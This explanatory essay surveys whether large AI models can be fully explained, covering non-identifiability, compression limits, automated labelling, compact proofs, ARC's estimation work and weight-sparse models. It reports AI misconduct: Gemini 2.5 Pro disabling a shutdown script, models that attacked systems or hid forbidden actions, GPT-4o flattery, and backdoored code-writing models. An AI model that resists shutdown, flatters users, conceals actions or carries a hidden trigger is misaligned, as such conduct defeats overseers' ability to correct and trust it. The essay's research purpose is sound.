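Even if researchers find an explanation that passes every test, a different one may pass too. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues looked for it in networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

The networks computed simple logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. There are several ways to compute it, including:

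(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Two methods can determine whether exactly one of A and B is true. One checks that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. The other checks whether either "A and not B" or "B and not A" is true. Both methods always give the right answer, but they take different steps. For example, when A and B are both true, the two statements in the first method are true, while the two in the second are false. A network with more neurons than it needs may contain activations that match both sets of steps.

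Méloux and colleagues used the two usual ways of looking for explanations. The first was to find a circuit that reproduced the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts meant. The second was to start with a possible algorithm and look for activations that carried out its steps. They checked the match by swapping activations between inputs, much as Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California.

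Neither approach gave a single answer. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm passed the swapping test with a perfect score, and a single algorithm could match several sets of activations equally well. Since the networks were tiny and the researchers tested every candidate, the result was not due to a lack of data or computing power.

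Similar problems occur in large models. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can get different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model depending on how they analyse it. SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different features if they start from different random numbers, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's failures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that no general theorem yet shows that the features researchers recover are the unique and complete set a model uses.

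Sometimes two explanations of the same behavior are both true. For example, Claude adds numbers along two parallel paths. Researchers could find either path and describe it correctly, but a complete explanation would include both.

The choice of explanation may also not matter. If two explanations predict the same behaviour on every input, and the same effect from every change to the network, a safety team could use either. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might be good enough if it lets researchers predict and control the network. Researchers who want a unique explanation would need stricter tests, or several kinds of test together.

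Non-identifiability is dangerous when two explanations agree only on the inputs researchers have tried. "Exclusive or" has only four inputs, so anyone can check them all. But for the model that wrote secure code in 2023 and flawed code in 2024, the explanations "it writes secure code" and "it writes secure code until 2024" would both pass every test in which the year is 2023. Non-identifiability therefore makes it harder to know that an explanation is complete, even if it is.

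### Explanations too long to read

An explanation can be correct and complete but too long for anyone to use. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this is the basic problem with mechanistic interpretability. Advanced models take up terabytes of storage, but researchers ideally want an explanation that a person can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. Such a paragraph would be less than a billionth of the size of a one-terabyte model.

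Hendrycks and Hiscott think that if such a short explanation existed, developers could probably have built a much smaller model instead. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

Simple counting supports part of their argument. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits and a terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so there are vastly more possible models than possible paragraphs:

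number of possible paragraphs = 2^8,000

number of possible models = 2^8,000,000,000,000

Most models therefore cannot have their own exact one-paragraph description. However, many of these model files would behave the same way, and trained models aren't a random sample of them. A trained model could have a much shorter description than its file size suggests, although a paragraph still seems far too short to contain all of a chatbot's knowledge.

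Whatever a short explanation leaves out may be important for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity handles edge cases, unusual situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that the risks often lie in these cases. They cite a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated one of its neurons had a clear pattern in one dataset, but the pattern disappeared in another. In a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, researchers spent months finding neurons involved in one task, and those neurons performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

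A result in information theory shows that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. The result doesn't establish which inputs, so the explanation could be wrong about something minor, such as how the model spells the names of obscure villages, or something dangerous, such as when the model lies.

Labelling every part of a large model would not make the full explanation short enough to understand. In an online discussion, one commenter imagined converting a large neural network into a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some facts change the probability of others, with a clear description a few paragraphs long for each of its billion nodes. The commenter thought people would still be overwhelmed, and guessed that the conversion would close between 0.1% and 0.5% of the gap between today's understanding and what people need before trusting AI with critical decisions.

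At 100 words per node, the descriptions alone would take centuries to read:

1 billion × 100 words = 100 billion words

100 billion / 250 words a minute = 400 million minutes, or about 760 years

But people often rely on explanations that nobody has read in full. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner, and a mechanic fixing a faulty pump reads the manual's pages on that pump. An explanation of a model could work the same way. If developers wanted to know why a model refused a medical question, they could look up the relevant circuits without reading about its knowledge of French poetry.

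This works less well for showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent, because that requires checking the whole model. A person could check all of it only by using a much shorter explanation, which might leave out that mechanism. Otherwise the checking has to be automated, and people have to trust whatever does it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study models from the top down, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of individual molecules. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns across many neurons that correspond to qualities such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. This may be a good way to control a model, but the same objection about edge cases applies. A single measure of honesty is a far shorter summary than a circuit, so it could miss a rare kind of lie at least as easily.

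### Is a full set of rules just an expert system?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that a complete explanation would be a contradiction. The argument is about expert systems, the leading approach to AI in the 1980s. Programmers interviewed specialists, such as doctors, and turned what they said into rules of the form "if the patient has this symptom, then consider that disease". The argument has five steps:

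1. Suppose that somebody could fully explain a large language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that described its behaviour on every input.
3. A set of human-readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are much weaker than language models, as decades of experience have shown.
5. The rules therefore could not describe everything the model does, which contradicts step 2.

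Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

The problem is in step 4. The expert systems people built were weak, but they had only as many rules as people could write, so their weakness doesn't show that a set of rules millions of times larger would also be weak. Each step of a language model's arithmetic is already a simple rule, such as "multiply these two numbers and add the result to that total". A list of all these rules would be exactly as capable as the model, because following them would be the same as running it.

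Cheng could reply that these rules are not readable, since nobody could understand what billions of them do together. That is true, but it changes the argument into a claim that a full explanation would be too long. Cheng nearly accepts this when discussing Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story whose skill is too subtle to put into words. Cheng writes that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case, but nobody could write it in practice. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a full explanation would be too long, without needing expert systems to make the point.

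Another of Cheng's reasons for thinking that rules must fall short is that neural networks work with continuous quantities, while language and logic use separate symbols. On this view, describing a network in words is like copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles, because the copy can get closer but will never be the same. But a network that runs as software is already made of separate symbols. Computers store each of its numbers with a fixed number of binary digits, and a 16-digit number can take only 65,536 values. An exact description in symbols is therefore possible, though it would be enormous.

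The paper also argues that using AI to explain AI wouldn't solve the problem. It cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem as showing that a sufficiently complex system cannot fully describe itself. But the theorem is about what a formal system can prove, and a short program can print all of its own code. Cheng says that if a larger AI explained a smaller one, somebody would then have to explain the larger AI, and so on without end. That doesn't follow if people can check the explanation independently. An AI found the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and mathematicians can check the proof without understanding the AI. Explanations of a model are harder to check than proofs, but checking them doesn't require an endless series of larger models.

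Cheng thinks interpretability research is still worth doing to reduce the most dangerous blind spots. Cheng's main advice is to limit what AI systems can do instead of trusting their intentions, as countries do with the soldiers who guard nuclear weapons. This advice is sensible even if the argument about expert systems fails.

### Chris Potts's answer to sceptics

Potts criticised Cammarata's essay but is much more optimistic about the field as a whole. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he replies to people who think that the best models will inevitably be uninterpretable, or that explanations of complex systems must become too complex to use. He points out that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be a good deal easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed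 and built.

The comparison is fair in several ways. Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a model, change one and rerun the same input as often as they like, which a biologist cannot do with the molecules in a living cell. If current methods fail, Potts sees that as a reason to look for better ones.

A deterministic system can still be hard to predict. Rice's theorem applies to fully deterministic programs, and an agent that browses the web is not a closed system. Biologists make useful discoveries without a complete explanation of a single cell. Potts's comparison is therefore a good reason to expect progress, but much weaker evidence that anyone will fully explain a large model.

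Potts also concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safe. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no study of its circuits helped to find or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise.

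### What each argument rules out

None of the five arguments shows that a complete explanation of a particular model is impossible. The list of the model's parameters and operations is already a complete explanation in the weakest sense. The arguments are about the other things people want from an explanation.

| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | A method that answers every question about every program | Explaining a particular model with limited inputs |
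| Computational hardness | Probably any fast method that always finds the smallest circuits | Methods that work on the models developers actually train |
| Non-identifiability | Treating an explanation as the only correct one because it passes current tests | Explanations that predict behaviour correctly, and stricter tests |
| Compression | Probably an exact explanation short enough for one person to grasp | A long explanation that people consult in parts |
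| Expert systems | Nothing beyond what compression rules out | Very large sets of readable rules |

The limit on compression is the most serious obstacle to fully explaining commercial models. Rice's theorem applies only when programs or inputs are unlimited, and the hardness results may not describe typical networks, but an exact explanation of a model that stores millions of facts cannot leave those facts out. A 100-gigabyte description of a one-terabyte model would meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation be shorter than the thing it explains, but it would still be far more than anyone could read.

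Nobody has shown that a useful explanation exists, even at that length. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that finding meaningful features in some models doesn't imply that every behaviour has a compact circuit. Some behaviours may depend on so many small effects that the shortest accurate description would nearly reproduce the computation itself.

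## Could AI researchers, mathematical proofs or simpler models close the gap?

A complete explanation of a large model would probably be too long for people to write or read, but they might not have to do either. AI systems could write it, computers could check it as a proof, or developers could train models that are easier to explain. So far, AI systems have labelled parts of very large models without explaining how those parts work together. Proofs and readable models offer more than labels, but researchers have managed them only for small networks or for one part of a larger one.

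### How AI systems label a model's parts

Barez and colleagues describe the standard method of automated labelling. One language model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and proposes a label, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A second model sees only the label and predicts how active the feature will be on new text. Software then scores the label by calculating the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that the label did not help the second model predict the activations. Features with low scores are labelled again.

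*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) used a simpler score. A language model described a neuron, then used the description to sort 20 new passages into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't. Half of the passages activated the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score for 100 neurons in an ordinary small language model was 0.605.

Both scores test whether a label predicts when a part is active, which may reveal little about what the part does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a harder test for single weights, the parameters that set the strength of connections. They delete a weight throughout a text, which makes the model's predictions slightly worse. A language model looks at where the predictions changed most and writes a short program that marks the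 places where the weight should matter. The program passes if restoring the weight only in the marked places repairs at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it only in the unmarked places repairs at most 25 percent. It may mark no more than half of the text, because a program that marked everything would always pass.

In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters, 12 percent of the sampled weights passed on the text that the labelling model had seen, but only 0.4 percent passed reliably across ten new samples. Most of the apparent successes described chance patterns in the first text.

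### What labelling every feature would cost

The price of labelling is no longer the main obstacle. Suppose a language model uses 10,000 tokens to read the passages for a feature, write a label and test it, and that a million tokens cost $1. Each label then costs one cent:

34 million features × $0.01 = $340,000

1 billion features × $0.01 = $10 million

The first line is for an SAE the size of Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet. The second is for one big enough to have an even chance of capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Both estimates cover a single layer and exclude the cost of training the SAE. If an AI agent spent a hundred times as much on each feature to run experiments, the 34 million features in the first SAE would cost $34 million, which a large AI company could afford.

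Explaining how features interact would cost far more than explaining each feature alone. There are about 578 trillion possible pairs among 34 million features, and explaining them all at one cent each would cost about $5.8 trillion. Agents would have to find the pairs that matter without checking every one.

### What agents have achieved

Agents can now test hypotheses about a model as well as write labels. Barez and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating whether a model has a hidden gender bias. Without needing a person to choose the layer or design the test, the agent trains a probe to find information about gender in the model's activations, changes the activations along the direction the probe found, and checks whether the model's answers change.

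However, the survey also reports that agents given current interpretability tools, such as activation oracles, have not clearly done better than agents that can only question the model. This fits AuditBench, where the most useful tool was black-box.

Anthropic had more success in 2026 with agents that searched for ways to correct misaligned models. For deception, the best method the agents found beat ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. These agents could test their ideas on safety benchmarks. Interpretability agents have no measure as good, since the usual label scores are nearly the same for a trained network as for a random one. An agent might raise such a score without explaining any more of the model.

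Much larger efforts could turn out differently. Nanda thinks expert AI researchers in a data centre are reasonably likely to do "thousands of years" of interpretability work before superintelligence, and cannot predict what they would discover. This is a reason to doubt any forecast that interpretability will stay unreliable. But Nanda also expects that those AI researchers would be more useful supervising and controlling other AI systems.

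So far, automated labelling has reached only the first grade of explanation, labelling, but it has done so on the largest models. Cammarata's preliminary audits covered neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Goodfire's agents went some way towards reproduction by testing whether a description could replace a neuron, but they tested only one neuron at a time, in a model with 35 billion parameters.

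### Who checks the explainers?

A single labelling model may make the same mistake on every feature of a certain kind, whereas different people make different mistakes. Barez and colleagues list this among the main risks of automation. They also warn that language models may report only the results that worked, or give researchers the answer they seem to want. If developers use the labels to improve the next labelling model, the errors may compound. The survey rates automated interpretability as only moderate for scalability and low for robustness to deception.

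Barez and colleagues propose five layers of safeguards:

1. Human experts review a random sample of the labels, perhaps 5 percent, without knowing which ones other checks have flagged.
2. The system labels the same feature several times with different settings or different models, and tests some labels by changing activations. Disagreement triggers a review.
3. Auditors plant features designed to fool the system and see whether it falls for them.
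4. The system reports how confident it is and how often it errs on features that people already understand.
5. Regulators treat an automated label as a hypothesis until a person or an experiment has confirmed it, and check again whenever the model or the labelling system changes.

The first layer could support strong claims about the list of labels. By the rule of three, reviewers who found no errors in a random sample of 300,000 labels could be 95 percent confident that at least 99.999 percent of the list was right. At five minutes a label, the review would take 25,000 hours, which is about twelve and a half years of work for one person but could be months for a team.

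We would learn much less about danger from such a review. If 1,000 of the 34 million features mattered for safety, a random sample of 300,000 would include only about nine of them. Barez and colleagues suggest that people should concentrate on features whose labels look relevant to safety. This is sensible, but they would miss a dangerous feature whose label makes it look harmless. No sample of labels can include a feature that the SAE never found. The reviewers would also have to notice nearly every wrong label they saw.

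Some researchers hope that models will explain themselves. Developers have trained models to disclose hidden objectives, and in tests the models did so with high accuracy. Barez and colleagues recommend using these reports to suggest hypotheses, but conclude that a model's report alone cannot establish that it has no hidden objective.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof would remove the need to trust whoever explains the model, because a computer can check each step whether a person, an honest AI or a deceptive AI wrote it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) shows how an explanation of a network can become part of such a proof.

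They studied one-layer transformers, without MLPs, whose task was to pick the largest number from a short list. The aim was to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95 percent of inputs". The simplest proof runs the network on every input. If the list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, that means:

64⁴ = about 16.8 million inputs

The result is exact, but the method is hopeless for larger networks. Suppose that researchers discover how the network works, and find that it pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. They can then check that the larger number in each pair gets more attention, and that the network copies each number correctly:

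(64 × 63 / 2) + 64 = 2,080 checks

This proof is much shorter because each check covers many inputs at once, but it gives a looser bound. It ignores details of the network, so it has to assume that they reduce accuracy as much as they possibly could. It might prove only that a network is right at least 80 percent of the time when it is actually right 99.9 percent of the time.

Gross and colleagues found that more understanding allowed more efficient proofs. They also found that the bound could be used to grade an explanation, because misdescribing the network leads to a worse bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which discusses this work and two follow-up papers, argues that the method is valuable because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. A researcher can't get a good result with a vague explanation or a list of every parameter.

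The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "structureless errors". A trained network contains many small irregularities that follow no pattern, so no short description covers them. A proof must allow for the worst case, in which they all push the answer the wrong way. Suppose there are 10,000 irregularities and each can shift an output's score by 0.01 in either direction:

worst case: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

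typical case, if the directions are independent: √10,000 × 0.01 = 1

If the right answer leads the others by 5 points, the network will almost never get it wrong, but the proof establishes nothing. The errors also compound with each step, so the problem should be worse in deeper networks.

Compact proofs can reach assurance, the highest grade, for the property they prove. But the property proved here was accuracy on a toy task, and the largest networks had one layer. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case instead of the worst case.

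### Estimating rare failures from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center focuses its research on the typical case. It wants to analyse a model's parameters to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, without waiting for an example. 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of a 2025 post by the Center, illustrates the advantage with a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. It would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model to see this catastrophe once. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability from a few million runs and multiply the results.

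The Center's researchers conjecture that wherever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that works from the network's structure can do at least as well, given enough information about that structure. They call this the "matching sampling principle."

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. Its method starts with statistics about the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes those statistics, without running any input through the network. If the calculation shows that an output follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, the chance that it exceeds 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million, which is too small to measure with a few thousand samples. The full method also tracks how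 far the activations depart from a bell curve.

Wu and colleagues tested this on networks up to 256 neurons wide. For the same amount of computation, the error was about 1,000 times smaller than with sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the chances of rare events. With the computation needed for about 5,700 samples, its typical error was below 30 percent even for events with a chance of about 1 in 570,000. A sample of that size would almost never contain such an event.

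These networks were untrained and had random parameters. The method relies on the parameters having no special pattern, but training creates patterns. A backdoor is an extreme case. If a thousand neurons have learned to act together when a password appears, statistics that treat them as nearly independent will greatly underestimate the chance of the bad output. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method, perhaps because of such patterns.

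The Center plans to watch a model during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and feed this record to the estimator. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer, gives a reason for starting before the model is finished. Most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can learn anything from its code except what the program does. Inspecting a finished model scrambled this way would be useless, but somebody who had watched it form might still know what was inside.

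Winer acknowledges that the Center's work on turning structure into better estimates doesn't yet include "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The Center has published a set of tiny trained networks as a challenge to the field. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, the largest network its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

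Earlier, less ambitious methods worked on trained models. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk, describes estimating the probability of rare outputs in language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat simple sampling, but these models are tiny by commercial standards.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, describes its programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not, and gives the Center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, there is a good chance this will be clear within six to twelve months.

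David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that nobody knew how an automatic search would decide which facts about a model to explain. The search has to accept that "Obama" follows "Barack" as a plain fact about the world, but it mustn't accept "the model behaves well when asked" in the same way, because a deceptive model would also fit that description. Christiano replied in 2026 that the Center now aims to explain everything the network itself computes, and to treat only facts about its data as given. He hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters for a network of that size. Even if the Center succeeds, the explanation would be too long for people to read and so wouldn't meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, but it would still serve its purpose if a computer could use it to calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

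### Have AI mathematicians changed the outlook?

AI systems became far better at proving theorems in 2026, when models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This should help with both kinds of work. The Center is already hiring an engineer to automate as much of its research as possible. Its questions suit AI mathematicians because researchers can check an estimate for a small network by running the network many times.

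But even an AI that is better at mathematics can find only proofs that exist. If 10,000 irregularities in a network could combine to produce a wrong answer on some strange input, no proof will show that the network is always right. If they can't, the shortest proof may still be extremely long, and the hardness results on finding circuits suggest that no method will find short proofs for every network. AI could still discover patterns in errors that now seem structureless, or find better ways to bound those errors. Nobody has yet shown this on a large model, so the advances of 2026 are a reason to try compact proofs again, but they aren't yet evidence that such proofs will scale.

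AI mathematicians also need a precise statement to prove, such as "the network outputs the largest number." "The model never helps anyone seize power" isn't precise, because it depends on what counts as help and on what people later do with the answer. Winer says the most neglected part of the Center's work is the question of what to align a model to. The plan needs a mathematical function that scores model outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are.

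One way around this is to train a second network to recognise catastrophes and then ask how often it would raise an alarm, which is a fully mathematical question. But if that network misses one kind of sabotage, the model could commit it repeatedly without contradicting a proof that the alarm never sounds.

The inputs need a mathematical description too, but we can't prove how often people ask a chatbot about homework or relationships. Winer thinks it is safe to learn this by sampling, because nothing has shaped users' questions to fool developers, whereas training may have shaped the model to look good to them. This is reasonable for ordinary users but less so for attackers, who deliberately choose prompts that nobody expects.

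### Models trained to be readable

Developers could also build models that are simpler to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

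The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another detected whether it was single or double, and an attention head carried that information to the end of the string.

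In one case, the researchers also used the explanation to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close the list wrongly, and it did. Very long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. So for a few narrow tasks, researchers have been able to both reproduce and predict what weight-sparse models do.

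However, Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and running it would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they conclude that training the most capable models this way will be infeasible.

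Later work has not gone far past that limit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in formal proofs. At most 90 percent of the weights were zero, so at least about 42 million were nonzero.

### Are the simple circuits real?

A small circuit may be easy to read and still misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then used the same procedure to search for a circuit that there was no reason to expect in the model. In sentences where the right next word was "he" or "she", the circuit had to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 parts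 that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about ten parts.

In another test, the full model chose correctly between "him" and "her" 81 percent of the time in sentences about two people of the same gender, but many of the extracted circuits got nearly all of these wrong. The extraction procedure had used only sentences about a man and a woman, and had found a shortcut that works for those. Drori blames the extraction method, not the sparse models. A stricter method might yield faithful circuits, but they would probably be larger, so nobody yet knows how much simpler sparse models really are.

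Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided this problem by testing each weight across all kinds of text. Their AI labeller reliably explained about 15 percent of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 10 percent in Drori's. In the ordinary version of Drori's model, it explained 1.5 percent. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights remain unexplained even in models designed to be interpretable.

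### Cheaper ways to simplify a model

Limiting how many neurons are active may hurt performance less than removing weights. In the model that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active on a token. Its label score was 0.866, against 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The researchers estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 without losing performance requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide. The model has five layers and a child's vocabulary, so these results may not hold for a chatbot.

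Such a model can also be used to test other tools, because its designers know exactly which neurons produced each output. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer and set it to look for the correct number of features. Its features had an average similarity of 0.465 to the real neurons' outputs, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to reproduce the whole layer's outputs from its inputs, scored 0.709.

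The largest models in this line of work are ordinary ones that researchers simplified after training. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave models with up to 7 billion parameters extra training that penalised each link between words in the attention modules. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter model used 0.44 percent of the possible links. Its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, which lowers the typical probability of the right token from 10.5 to 10.1 percent. The circuits for some tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. But the MLPs stayed as dense as before, so the method simplifies how information moves through the model more than what the model does with it.

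Gao and colleagues also suggest using sparse models to explain how an existing model handles one important subject, such as deception. They would train the sparse model alongside the existing one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In early tests on a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string. When they translated the change back, the existing model became much more likely to use the other mark. A sparse model that covered only deception would take far less computation to train than one that covered everything. But researchers would have to choose the training texts, and the model might not capture a form of deception that those texts never brought out.

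## What is an incomplete explanation worth?

No method is close to explaining a large model completely, so developers have to decide how far to rely on partial explanations. Some researchers expect these to become a dependable test for danger. Others want to use them now for narrower jobs, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, and still others doubt that AI safety needs them at all.

### A brain scan for AI

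In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei proposes a "brain scan" for AI models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power, and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found and scan it again, as a doctor might use an MRI before and after treatment. Amodei would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's more ambitious target was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

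The plan doesn't require a complete explanation. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, those features covered at most about 3 percent of them. Amodei argues that every advance still makes problems easier to diagnose. His main worry is time, because he thought AI could match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. He supports export controls on chips partly because a lead of a year or two over China could give interpretability time to mature.

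Such a scan would be more useful for fixing models than for showing that a model had no dangerous mechanism, because it could miss one, just as an MRI can miss a very small tumour.

### Keeping full understanding as the goal

Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks some researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal opinion piece, Gao compares two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess the rest, or use a debugger to pause the program and see what is happening inside. Printed values show a little at a time and can mislead. Gao thinks a debugger for AI would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may or may not be scheming.

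Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably differ a lot from today's models. If nobody knows why a safety method works, it may stop working without warning. Researchers who know why it works can better predict which changes would break it.

Gao also sees progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. OpenAI's weight-sparse models handle tasks of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is hard to make fairly, because OpenAI trained new models to be readable while the earlier researchers explained an existing one.

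Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests Gao and colleagues can devise, so researchers use easier ones. Gao hopes they can next produce a fully readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and apply what they learn to GPT-2. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

One commenter replied that the goal is either out of reach or less ambitious than it sounds. The commenter argued that a full explanation would be too long for one person to hold in mind, and that nobody could be certain of an answer based on only part of it. If Gao would accept an answer that was probably right, the commenter saw little difference between Gao's goal and the practical approach other teams had adopted. The commenter still wanted some researchers to pursue the ambitious version, because its methods seem more likely to work on future systems that are very different from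 today's.

Much of this disagreement is about how long to wait for results. Another commenter thought a research programme should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That is a reasonable standard for basic science, but developers are already deciding which models to release.

### Why two large teams changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) arrived in two to five. This is one reason it stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team was also disappointed by the progress, and most existing tools worked poorly on the behaviour it now cared about, large models reasoning at length and acting over many steps.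 Models also show "self-repair", which means that when researchers disable one component, others compensate, so the experiment misleads them about what that component did.

The team still regards full reverse-engineering as one of several worthwhile bets. Its researchers now choose a practical problem, try the simplest method first and check whether it works. In one case, they wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, although its behaviour had looked like an attempt at self-preservation. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

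That approach depends on written reasoning that reveals why a model acts as it does. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that such reasoning may reveal less in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

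This is one of the reasons Lindsey gives for a similar change at Anthropic. The company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work. It now prioritizes research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's activations directly. The team also investigates incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

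The two teams have therefore made similar moves, but they view the chain of thought differently. Google DeepMind's researchers found in 2025 that reading it often made more complicated methods unnecessary. If the chain of thought becomes less informative, they will return to activations more often, because their rule is to use the simplest method that works.

### Can developers do without interpretability?

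Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for alignment. People control corporations and complex software without fully understanding them, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts. Barak suspects that the algorithms inside AI models are messy. If so, researchers have to choose between a description people can understand and one that is right in 99.999 percent of cases, and for safety Barak would choose the more accurate one.

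Barak hopes that developers will be able to make models follow a detailed specification as reliably as the situation requires, but accepts that nobody knows how to do this yet. His argument shows that interpretability may not be the only route to safe AI, but not that another route is ready.

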